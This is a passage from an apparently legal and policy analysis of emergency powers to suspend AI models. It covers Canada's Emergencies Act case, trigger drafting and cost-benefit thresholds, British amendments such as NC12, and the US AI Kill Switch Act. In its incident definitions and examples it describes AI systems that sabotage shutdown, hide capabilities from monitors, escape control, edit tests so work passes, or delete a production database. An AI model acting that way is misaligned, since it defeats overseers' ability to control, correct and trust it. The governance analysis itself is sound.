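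Other information counted against a declaration. CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet its statute's definition of a threat to the security of Canada. On 14 February, the Clerk of the Privy Council, the country's most senior civil servant, asked for an alternative assessment, but nobody completed one before the government acted. In her memorandum advising the prime minister to invoke the Act, she promised a more detailed threat assessment "under separate cover", but later testified that no such written assessment existed. She also conceded in the memorandum that its conclusion about security threats might be "vulnerable to challenge".

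The head of the national police, the RCMP, had written that police had not yet used all the tools available under existing legislation. When the federal government consulted the provinces that morning, most thought the declaration unnecessary. The day before, police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, the busiest crossing to the United States.

### Why the declaration failed in court

Justice Mosley of the Federal Court ruled the declaration unlawful on 29 January 2024. He found neither reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat to security nor evidence that existing laws could not have dealt with the protests. The government appealed, and on 16 January 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed with him.

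The government argued that courts should defer heavily to the Cabinet in a fast-moving crisis. The appeal judges accepted this for the choice to declare an emergency once the statutory conditions are met, since that choice involves policy and limited public resources, but not for whether the conditions are met. They also held that the Cabinet did not have to be right about the threat. It had to act reasonably in finding reasonable grounds to believe that one existed.

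The question of security threats depended largely on the meaning of "serious violence". The judges held that violence against people had to involve at least bodily harm, and that purely economic losses, such as those from blocking a bridge without destroying it, were not violence against property. They found the remaining evidence, Coutts and some vague reports of assault and intimidation, insufficient. CSIS's opinion did not bind the Cabinet but deserved substantial weight, and the government had acted without waiting for the second assessment it had requested.

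The government also did not meet the requirement of a national emergency. The judges found no evidence that the protests in Ottawa endangered lives, health or safety, though they were unpleasant for residents. Police could already make arrests for assault, intimidation and blocking a highway, and a court had issued an injunction. Ottawa lacked enough police officers willing and able to enforce the law, and the emergency measures did not supply any. The government had also left most provinces' objections unanswered.

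The judges agreed that requiring the Cabinet to check every statute before acting would be unrealistic, but they expected some explanation of why existing laws would fail. In court, the government's lawyers argued that soldiers lacked the training and equipment to clear protesters. The judges refused to let the lawyers add this reason afterwards, because the Cabinet had not mentioned it in its published reasons.

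Some of the court's evidence is more open to dispute than the judgment suggests. The judges treated the police chief's email as advice to the Cabinet, but she had sent it to a minister's chief of staff, and she testified that she had not been able to present her view at the crisis meeting on 13 February. They also cited a police report that was apparently finished a few hours after the declaration. The government accused the lower court of judging with hindsight, and that complaint has some force on these two points. It is much weaker on the missing threat assessment, because the government knew on the day of the declaration that it did not have one.

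Experienced judges disagreed about the case. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the threshold, though he observed that words such as "threat" and "serious" leave room for reasonable disagreement. Mosley wrote that he had at first leaned towards upholding the declaration and might have supported it had he been present when the decision was made. The appeal court still found the Cabinet's belief unreasonable, because Parliament had defined the threat and the Cabinet could not rely on a looser definition of its own. If that is right, the case depended more on what the Cabinet had to believe than on how much proof it had.

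Mosley suspected that a definition designed to restrain a spy agency was a poor threshold for emergency powers, but he had to apply it. An AI statute could run into the same difficulty if its drafter borrows "incident" or "compromise" from cybersecurity law, because those terms may exclude dangers that nobody had in mind when that law was written. A last-resort requirement would also give developers a strong argument if a company has already suspended its own model, or if an existing regulator can order it to do so. A minister would then have to explain why that is not enough.

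The government applied on 17 March 2026 to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada. CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) reports a government spokesperson saying that it wanted to keep the tools it needed to protect Canadians. The court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that it agreed on 22 October to hear the appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The last written arguments are due on 10 May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date. The issues include how courts should review an emergency proclamation, so the final ruling could change how much they defer to the government. Until then the 2026 judgment stands. The measures lasted nine days, and the challengers waited almost two years for their first ruling.

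### Three ways to draft the condition

A legislature can make an emergency power depend on the facts, on the official's belief about the facts, or on a definition that builds the belief into the emergency itself. In simplified form, the three versions might read:

- **Emergency in fact:** "If an AI emergency exists, the minister may suspend a model."
- **Belief in a defined emergency:** "If the minister reasonably believes that an AI emergency exists, she may suspend a model." Another section defines an AI emergency as, say, the escape of a dangerous model from its developer's control.
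- **Emergency defined as belief:** "An AI emergency is a situation in which the minister reasonably believes that a dangerous model has escaped from its developer's control." She may suspend a model during an AI emergency.

The Emergencies Act follows the second pattern, and the British amendment NC12 follows the third.

A minister can make an honest mistake on good evidence. Suppose a developer tells the government on Monday that a dangerous model has copied itself to servers abroad. The logs show the transfer, and government testers examine them and agree, so the minister suspends the model. On Thursday an engineer discovers that the logs came from a simulated network used in a training exercise, and that the model never copied itself abroad.

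If the statute requires an actual emergency, the order was unlawful from the start, because no model had escaped. Under the other two versions of the statute, the order was lawful when she made it. After Thursday she would no longer have grounds for the belief, so she could not renew the order, and a court could end it if she refused to withdraw it.

Requiring that an emergency actually exist gives developers the most protection against mistakes, but it holds officials responsible for facts that nobody could have known. It also allows a decision to pass the test by luck. A minister who suspends a model because of an anonymous message, and turns out to be right, satisfies this version of the test but fails the other two.

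The second and third versions are almost the same for the power to issue an order. In both, a court asks whether the minister held the belief and had a proper basis for it, and the third can be just as precise about what she must believe. They differ in their effect on other parts of the statute that use the word "emergency". For example, a section might require developers to preserve all logs during an AI emergency. If a model escapes on Friday and only its developer knows, the duty begins on Friday under the second version. Under the third, it begins only when the minister forms her belief, and the logs may be gone by then. In the false alarm, the duty applies from Monday to Thursday under the third version and never applies under the second.

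| Situation | Emergency in fact | Belief in a defined emergency | Emergency defined as belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model escapes; minister has good evidence | Order lawful | Order lawful | Order lawful |
| No escape; minister has good evidence of one | Order unlawful | Order lawful | Order lawful |
| Model escapes; minister acts on a rumour | Order lawful | Order unlawful | Order unlawful |
| Model escapes; only the developer knows | Developer must keep logs | Developer must keep logs | No duty yet |

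A drafter can remove most of this difference by attaching such duties to the escape itself instead of to the "emergency".

### Belief in a disaster and belief in a risk

What an official must believe can matter more than how strongly she must believe it. Suppose the best evidence suggests a 2% chance that a model will cause a disaster this month. A minister cannot reasonably believe that the disaster will happen, or even that it is probable. But if the statute requires only a reasonable belief that there is a serious risk of disaster, the same evidence may be enough, because a 2% chance of a very large disaster is arguably a serious risk even if the disaster never happens.

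According to a passage from *Nguesso v. Canada* (2015), included in Alexi's *What is the meaning of the "reasonable grounds to believe" language?*, "reasonable grounds to believe" normally implies probability, but the concept of being "at risk" already includes possibility. The evidence must still support the belief, but the belief is about a possibility.

Even under a risk-based condition, the minister needs compelling and credible information that the chance is around 2%, such as repeated tests in which the model occasionally disabled its safeguards, together with reasons to think this could lead to a disaster outside the laboratory. Being unable to rule out a disaster is not enough, since that is true of any powerful technology. The developer can challenge the tests or the reasoning, and can also argue that a risk of this size is not "serious".

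That argument is hard to settle if the statute doesn't define "serious". People accept a small chance of a minor accident every day, but a 2% chance of a crash would ground an airline. The acceptable chance depends on how bad the outcome would be and how burdensome it would be to avoid.

### When a risk justifies an order

A simple calculation makes this relationship precise. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster if the government does nothing, *L* the loss that an order would avert, and *C* the cost of the order. Without an order, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With an order that certainly works, the loss is *C*, whatever would otherwise have happened. The order is therefore worth making when:

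**p × L > C**

Dividing both sides by *L* gives *C* ÷ *L*, the lowest probability that justifies acting. Judge Learned Hand used almost the same formula in a 1947 American negligence case to decide whether a barge owner had taken enough care.

Suppose that suspending a model for a month would cost its developer and customers $500 million, and that the disaster the suspension is meant to prevent would cause $50 billion of damage. The minister should act if the probability of the disaster exceeds 1%. At 2%, the expected loss is $1 billion, twice the cost of the suspension. If the disaster would cause only $10 billion of damage, the threshold rises to 5%, and at 2% the suspension would cost more than it saves.

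A condition that requires belief in the disaster itself does not account for these differences. Suppose, for illustration, that a court took reasonable grounds to mean a probability of at least 40%. In the $50 billion case, the minister could not act between 1% and 40%, although an order would be worthwhile throughout that range. For a disaster costing $1 billion, an order is worthwhile only above 50%, so at 45% the same condition would allow an order that costs more than it is expected to save.

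The formula is hard to apply in practice, mainly because nobody knows *p*. Suppose a model escapes in one of fifty test runs. That suggests a rate of 2%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. Even if every escape led to the disaster, the expected loss could be anywhere from about $25 million to more than $5 billion, a range too wide to settle whether to spend $500 million. It may be better to suspend the model for a few days, long enough for independent testers to run it several hundred more times. The basic formula doesn't include the value of what they would learn.

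An order may also fail. The developer may miss a copy of the model, or a rival may release something equally dangerous. If the order has a one-in-four chance of preventing the disaster, the minister should multiply the expected benefit by a quarter. The threshold in the $50 billion case then rises from 1% to 4%, and a 2% risk no longer justifies the order. Anyone who wants to suspend a model therefore has to show both that the model is dangerous and that suspending it would work.

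False alarms are the third difficulty. If ministers act every time the risk reaches 2%, then on average 49 of every 50 orders will be made when no disaster was coming. The orders can still be worthwhile, because fifty of them cost $25 billion and avert, on average, one disaster costing $50 billion. But each false alarm may make developers slower to report problems and the public less willing to believe the next warning. If that damage comes to $600 million per false alarm, it adds about $588 million to the expected cost of each order. The total of nearly $1.1 billion then exceeds the expected benefit of $1 billion, so ministers should not act at 2%.

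Courts are unlikely to require a minister to produce such a calculation, and putting a dollar value on deaths would be contentious. A statute could still require her to consider the likelihood and size of the harm and the order's cost and chance of working, and to record her reasons before signing it.

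## The British proposals: an emergency defined by the minister's reasonable belief

NC12, Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, defines an AI emergency as a situation in which the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that a protected computer system has suffered a "security or operational compromise", that an AI system caused or contributed to it, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) gives these conditions in the text as it stood on 3 June 2026.

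The amendment provides that regulations "may confer" a power to shut down data centres and AI systems. A minister would have had to write those regulations before using the power, and a government that opposed it could have chosen never to write them. Some duties would have applied without the regulations, including one to report to Parliament every six months on what causes AI emergencies.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates NC12 by presenting it as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence, meaning AI that can escape human oversight and upend international stability. That phrase describes one of the topics that the six-monthly reports must cover and is not part of the trigger.

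Leaving the power to regulations gives a company one advantage in challenging it, because British courts can usually quash regulations that breach the European Convention on Human Rights but cannot quash an Act of Parliament that does.

### An existing compromise

NC12 requires at least one "relevant" network or information system to be compromised already. A reliable warning that an attack will begin tomorrow would not be enough.

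This condition comes from cybersecurity law and leaves out dangers that don't involve breaking into or disabling computers. For example, it doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a terrorist group workable instructions for making a pathogen. It covers the theft of an unreleased model from its developer only if an AI system helped the thieves compromise the network.

The amendment doesn't define "relevant". The bill mainly protects the systems behind essential services, such as electricity, water and health care, along with some digital and IT companies, so a break-in at a business outside those groups might not count. The word "operational" suggests that the trigger doesn't require an intruder. If a grid operator's own AI system shut down substations by mistake, that could well be an operational compromise.

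The wording also differs slightly from that of the Canadian Emergencies Act, which requires the cabinet to *believe* on reasonable grounds, whereas the British minister must *have* reasonable grounds to believe. A court would probably still require a genuine belief, although the literal wording would let her act on evidence she did not find convincing. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the RUC* (1997), the House of Lords interpreted similar words in an arrest power as requiring a genuine suspicion.

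### The AI system's contribution

An AI system need only have contributed to the compromise, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". The condition therefore covers both an agent that breaks into a hospital network on its own and criminals who use a chatbot to write part of their malware. As such tools become common, most serious cyberattacks may meet the condition.

Proving the contribution is harder. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested the attackers had used AI tools, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. That inference may be reasonable, but it doesn't identify the AI system, and a minister who wanted to shut the system down would need to know which one it was and where it was running. If the attackers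 had used a downloadable model on their own machines, there might be no British data centre to close.

The attack would probably not have met the next condition anyway. The department took services offline as a precaution, but it kept paying benefits, and Burnham said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

### "Catastrophic risk"

NC12 defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes:

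- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services;
- significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities;
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This definition covers some events that fall well short of what most people would call a catastrophe. The WannaCry attack of 2017 led English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. If an AI system contributed to a similar attack today, a minister could reasonably call the result large-scale disruption to an essential service.

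Much more expensive attacks might not qualify. Miller recalls that hackers shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month and cost the retailer Marks & Spencer around £300 million in profit. Those losses far exceed the $100 million threshold for one category of incident in the American AI Kill Switch Act, but carmaking and clothes shops are not obviously essential services. Baroness Northover proposed adding vehicle manufacturing and large-scale food retail to the bill's list of essential activities, in an amendment printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Whether an attack on a car company could trigger emergency powers over AI might therefore depend on a separate debate about which industries the bill should protect.

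"Reasonable likelihood" has no specified probability. British courts use a similar phrase in asylum cases, where applicants must show "a reasonable degree of likelihood" that they would be in danger, which means a probability well below 50%. A court might interpret NC12 in the same way, although deciding whether to close a data centre is very different from deciding whether to shelter a refugee.

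NC12 also lets the minister judge each condition separately, without combining the uncertainties. Suppose an electricity company confirms from its logs that hackers are inside its network. Investigators put the chance that an AI system helped them at 50%, and engineers put the chance of large-scale blackouts at 20%. If the two are independent, there is only a 10% chance that this is an AI-assisted attack that will cause large-scale blackouts. But the minister may still act if 50% is enough for reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed and 20% is a reasonable likelihood of blackouts.

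This is defensible when an order is brief and does little harm, such as one disconnecting a single AI service overnight. It is harder to defend when an order closes a data centre that serves hundreds of customers, and NC12 does not require the minister to weigh the harm an order would do against the danger. She would still have to act proportionately where human rights law applies, but a drafter could easily have put that requirement in the clause.

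### Models in training or internal use

Under NC12, the AI system that contributes to the compromise must be "used or deployed" by a data centre, which means made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. This excludes models still in training, finished models that a company uses only to write code or run experiments, models sold only abroad, and models shared with only a few outside testers, unless those testers include an essential service. If any of these models broke into the National Health Service's computers and stopped hospitals from treating patients, the incident would not qualify as an emergency under NC12.

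This is a serious gap, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were undergoing tests. An attack carried out by a public model and an unreleased one together would fall outside the gap, because the public model's contribution would be enough. If a developer were running a modified version of a public model in its laboratory, a court would have to decide whether the two were the same AI system.

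The amendment's preparatory duties are broader than its trigger. Regulations under NC12 would have to require operators of data centres that train AI or run finished systems to install shutdown equipment, maintain secure communication channels with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. An operator could therefore spend money preparing to stop a training run, even though the training run alone could never give the minister a reason to stop it.

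### Lord Clement-Jones's version

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had tabled a revised text in the House of Lords by 14 August 2026. It keeps the reasonable-grounds test and the definition of catastrophic risk but changes which AI systems can cause an emergency. The system must be "operating from data centres" or "deployed on a substantial scale", so a model in internal use can trigger the power if it runs in a data centre. A model in training arguably can too, because developers now train agents partly by having them carry out tasks, which is a form of operating.

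However, Clement-Jones did not also widen the list of things the minister may shut down. She may close a data centre or switch off an AI system deployed on a substantial scale. She could therefore order a company to turn off only the public chatbot that caused an emergency, but if an internal model caused it, her only direct option would be to close the whole data centre, along with everything else running there. This can't have been the intention, and adding the words "operating from a data centre" to the list would fix it.

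His version also covers AI providers, meaning companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. They would share the duties to install equipment, hold exercises and review what went wrong before restarting. The government could then order a developer to act itself, without going through the data centre that rents it machines. A company that never releases its models would still not be an AI provider.

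Breaching these duties would carry up to two years in prison under Clement-Jones's version, whereas NC12 creates an offence without setting a penalty. In both versions, operators commit the offence if they fail to meet requirements set by regulations, and Clement-Jones's version also covers AI providers. Neither version separately makes it a crime to ignore a shutdown order, so the regulations would have to do that.

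### What happens after an order

Both amendments require the Secretary of State to lay a report before Parliament within seven days of an order, giving her reasons, and to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. She would therefore have to commit to an explanation early, which matters because a court may refuse to consider reasons she invents later. But neither House has to approve the order, and it would remain in force even if both condemned it.

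The right to apply to the High Court in NC12 covers only a separate set of enforcement powers, which the minister may use if she reasonably believes that someone is breaching the preparatory duties or is about to. These powers include closing premises and turning off systems. A company facing these measures would receive written reasons and could ask the court to change or cancel them, or to award compensation. A data centre that had met every duty and then received a shutdown order could seek only ordinary judicial review, which does not normally lead to compensation.

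Clement-Jones's text also contains a drafting error. He inserted a subsection on penalties without updating the cross-references that follow it, so the right to apply to the court now refers to the penalties subsection, which gives the minister no powers. A judge would probably correct such an obvious slip, and Parliament could have done so before passing the clause, but the error affects the amendment's only special route to court.

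### Acting on a capability alone

ControlAI also drafted a complete law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, that would let the government act before any compromise. The bill would ban the development of AI systems able to overpower or evade the British state, and its clause 29 would give the emergency power to the Home Secretary. The draft has no legal force.

The trigger depends on four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it with no more than nominal human involvement. The Home Secretary may issue an emergency direction if she reasonably believes that a skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary to prevent or reduce that risk.

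The Home Secretary can issue a direction even if nothing has gone wrong and the developer has broken no rule. The direction can stop a particular activity or the use of particular equipment, so it could halt a training run. It lasts up to six months, and she can renew it any number of times if she reviews the evidence and gives Parliament her reasons. She does not have to report the first direction to Parliament, and the draft provides no special appeal.

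Clause 29 sets stricter requirements than NC12 for making the order itself. The Home Secretary must consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how the order would affect lawful work, and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. She must also set out the evidence behind the direction, which would give a court something specific to examine.

The weak point is the word "approaching". Each model is usually better at hacking than the last, so in some sense every new model is approaching a dangerous level. The remaining words narrow this a little, but a developer and a minister looking at the same test results could reasonably disagree about how close the danger was. For other purposes, the draft lets regulations set test scores that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a skill has improved. Clause 29 would be easier to apply fairly if it used similar scores.

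Clause 29 would also matter less because the rest of the draft is so strict. It would already be a crime to automate AI research or to try to improve any of the four skills materially. A company that complied with those bans would have little frontier development left to suspend. The emergency power is mainly for dangers that arise by accident, or that the authorities notice before they can prove an offence. Disobeying a direction is an offence only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so ControlAI's draft could not punish a company for continuing a training run entirely in the United States.

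### Does the Civil Contingencies Act already suffice?

Britain already has a general emergency statute, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and it covers more AI dangers than NC12 would. Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in all or part of the United Kingdom. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security also qualifies. Threats to human welfare include anything that may cause deaths, injuries or damage to property, or disrupt communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The event can take place abroad.

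Section 21 sets three conditions for making emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; new rules must be necessary to prevent, control or reduce some aspect or effect of it; and the need for them must be urgent. Existing law is less of an obstacle than under Canada's Emergencies Act, because it is enough that this law might not be sufficiently effective or that relying on it would risk serious delay.

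The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them if there is no time for that. Whoever makes them must be "satisfied" that the conditions are met. The same word gave the Home Secretary absolute discretion in the first version of Regulation 18B, but since *Tameside* (1976), a case about school reorganisation, courts have checked whether a minister who claims to be satisfied had facts to support the conclusion.

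The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including confiscating property and banning specified activities, provided the measures are proportionate to the emergency. They could close a data centre or stop a British training run. The safeguards are also stronger than NC12's. The regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them, and in any case after 30 days, although the government can make new ones.

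The table compares the four triggers in hypothetical situations, assuming that the minister has good evidence for each.

| Situation | NC12 | Clement-Jones version | Draft bill, clause 29 | Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a public chatbot to disable hospital networks across England | Met | Met | Only if the chatbot has a dangerous skill it can use independently | Met |
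| An unreleased model escapes from a test in a data centre and disables the same networks | Not met | Met | Probably met | Met |
| Tests show that an unreleased model could do this alone, but it has attacked nothing | Not met | Not met | Probably met | Arguable; the need must be urgent |
| A public chatbot helps a terrorist group design a pathogen, and an attack is close | Not met | Not met | Only if the chatbot has a dangerous skill it can use independently | Met |

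Since ministers would not be helpless in an AI disaster without a new power, the better argument for one is that it would improve preparation. The Act's planning duties fall on emergency services, councils, health bodies, utilities and transport operators, but not on AI developers. A minister could sign emergency regulations during an attack and then find that nobody at the data centre knew how to isolate one customer's machines. NC12's exercises and secure channels address this problem, and they would be useful even if the shutdown power came from the 2004 Act.

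The Act is also awkward to use against dangers that build slowly. When COVID-19 reached Britain in 2020, the government passed a new statute instead of using the Act. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, said that ministers had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency. Many lawyers doubted that reading, because the Act does not require an emergency to be a surprise. But a government that accepted Rees-Mogg's reading would face the same difficulty with an AI model whose abilities had been rising for months. No government used the power to make emergency regulations in the Act's first two decades, so no court has settled the point.

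Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is another possible route, since it lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies for national security purposes. A government amendment in the 26 August edition of UK Parliament's running list describes these as directions in "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". Since the bill regulates data centres, a minister might be able to give orders to one without any clause on AI. It is much less clear whether she could give orders to a foreign developer whose model a British company merely uses.

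### The government's refusal

Sobel argued that coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure were a serious threat and that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. He also appealed to sovereignty in an article for ControlAI titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch". The peers who took up the idea in September also presented it as a matter of national security.

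Ministers had already signalled that they wanted a narrow bill. In the Lords debate on 14 July, reported by Westminster Brief, the minister called the rules the bill updates a targeted measure to protect essential services and said, "We regulate only where we must". When the government rejected Clement-Jones's amendment in the autumn, its official position, as TechRadar summarises it, was that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop others from building or misusing them.

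That is an odd reply to the amendment. Clement-Jones proposed letting a minister close a particular data centre or shut down a particular system after it had contributed to a serious attack in Britain, rather than turning off AI in general. The government could have made better arguments about the mismatch between the trigger and the available orders, the missing time limit, or the overlap with the Civil Contingencies Act.

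The position is odder still because ministers were considering a similar power. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such a restriction could not stop anyone from building or misusing the systems abroad either. Perhaps ministers objected mainly to a shutdown power designed by others, or to having one in this bill.

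ITPro accepted the power but argued that a kill switch solves only half the problem, because British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. MPs had rejected a related proposal on 16 June, voting 255 to 77 against a new clause that would have required a national strategy on digital sovereignty, according to a summary of the debate on the website of the MP Valerie Vaz. The two aims can conflict, because a country with no leading AI developer of its own may have nothing to replace the foreign system its hospitals use if it shuts that system down.

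Smith worries that regulation will also slow Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures are relevant to rules that every developer must satisfy before release, but they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to an emergency power that a minister might never use. A developer could still reasonably hesitate to invest in a country where ministers can close its data centre on vague grounds.

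By October the government's language had moved closer to Sobel's. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience in London that if the state could not control the technologies the country depends on, its people could not either. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She noted that even incident reporting might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack.

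### The government's October clause

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its own clause, which the Lords added to the bill. The clause's stated aim, according to Telecompaper, is to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Miller's and Smith's accounts differ on what must happen before the government can use it. Miller reads it as requiring that a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has already caused an incident, which would make this an incident trigger. Smith mentions no such condition, and if she is right, the government can use at least some of the clause's powers without an emergency.

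Smith and Miller also focus on different companies when discussing who is covered. Smith says the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier, wherever it is based, if an energy company or data centre uses its model. Miller is more concerned with ordinary businesses that run AI agents without monitoring them.

Miller objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. Suppose a hospital supplier gives an agent access to patient records and never monitors it, and the agent deletes the records. The supplier could argue that it had no oversight to lose. The objection is weaker when applied to the words "or control", because a company that decides what an agent may do has some control over it, and loses that control when the agent does something else.

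Miller's second objection is that near misses fall outside the clause. At his own company, HelmGuard, agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and the company's defences stopped one that tried to fetch secrets from a live system. Miller says that this caused no incident, so any report would be voluntary. He may underestimate the government's power to ask questions. In August the bill defined an incident to include an event *capable* of having an adverse effect, and Baroness Neville-Jones had proposed narrowing this to events *likely* to have one. If the AI clause relies on the broader definition, an agent's blocked attempt to steal passwords could count. But the company would still have no duty to report the attempt, so the government might not know there was anything to investigate.

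A minister would need information of this kind to meet a reasonable-grounds test. Lord Tarassenko had sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The institute has been evaluating the newest models, but WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes this to work with developers and the US government, so the evaluations appear to depend on their cooperation. A developer that expected an emergency order would have a strong reason to cooperate less.

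On 29 November, with the bill due to return to the Lords on 7 December, the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to Nation.Cymru, he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and said that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement allowing people to intervene when AI systems go wrong. Neither Miller nor Smith describes a power in the October clause to intervene in that way. If an investigation under the clause found a dangerous agent still running in a British data centre, the minister would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act or the bill's national security directions to stop it.

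## Triggers that require an incident to have happened: the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Ted Lieu's office published a U.S. House draft of the bill dated 13 July 2026, ten days before he and Nathaniel Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917. The draft's definitions largely determine how much power the Secretary would have.

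The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he can reintroduce the bill in a friendlier House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a large majority in November. Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking post in the new House.

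### Who the bill covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

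The revenue test can delay coverage of new companies. Suppose a company releases its first model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. It earned nothing from the model in 2026, so the bill would not cover the company until January 2028.

An established developer would probably qualify through its older products, but it is unclear whether the bill would then also cover its new and unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. However, the definition of a covered system mentions only computing cost, and the shutdown duties extend to any covered system "of such covered entity". A company that qualifies through one product could therefore arguably receive an order about a model that only its own staff use. This wider reading avoids the odd result that a developer's newest model is exempt until it has earned enough money.

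A regulation could settle the question. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's computer security agency. Regular updates make sense because computing gets cheaper, but they would also let the Secretary, who holds the emergency power, decide whom it covers.

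Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The July draft has no clause exempting them. A company that earned enough from hosting such a model could meet both thresholds, but switching off its own servers would not stop the downloaded copies.

### What counts as an incident

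The draft lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

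The draft gives four examples of loss of control, though other behaviour can also count. A system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its own safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. Sabotage doesn't require misbehaviour by the AI system, since the definition would cover an employee disabling the shutdown control.

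The word "goal" is likely to cause disputes over what counts as loss of control. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with login credentials. Because the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, its developer could argue that there was no unintended goal and therefore no loss of control. The Secretary could answer that deleting the database had become a goal in itself, or that the agent had disobeyed instructions in a high-stakes setting. A definition based on unauthorised actions would avoid this dispute.

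The definitions also cover some trivial events. A programming agent told to fix faulty software sometimes edits the tests instead so that the software passes. The agent is then pursuing an unintended goal, and if it hides the edit from a monitoring program, it has also concealed an action. Neither category has a minimum severity, so a company with millions of users might have such incidents every week. The trigger would then hardly restrict the Secretary, and the company's main protection would be the rule that orders must be proportionate. A court could narrow the trigger by reading "loss of control" in light of the serious examples that follow it, but Congress could do this more reliably by adding a severity threshold.

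### The Secretary's determination

The Secretary would act through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. After determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The draft doesn't require the Secretary to try a milder measure first, although a full shutdown would be hard to defend as proportionate if suspending one account would have been enough.

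The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the determination, but the draft sets no deadline. The draft also gives the company no hearing before the order and no right to written reasons.

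The draft sets no standard of belief for the determination, so courts would probably review it under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general American statute on official decisions. Under that Act, courts set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which roughly means that the official ignored important evidence or gave reasons that don't support the conclusion. In practice, this is close to the objective part of a reasonable-grounds test.

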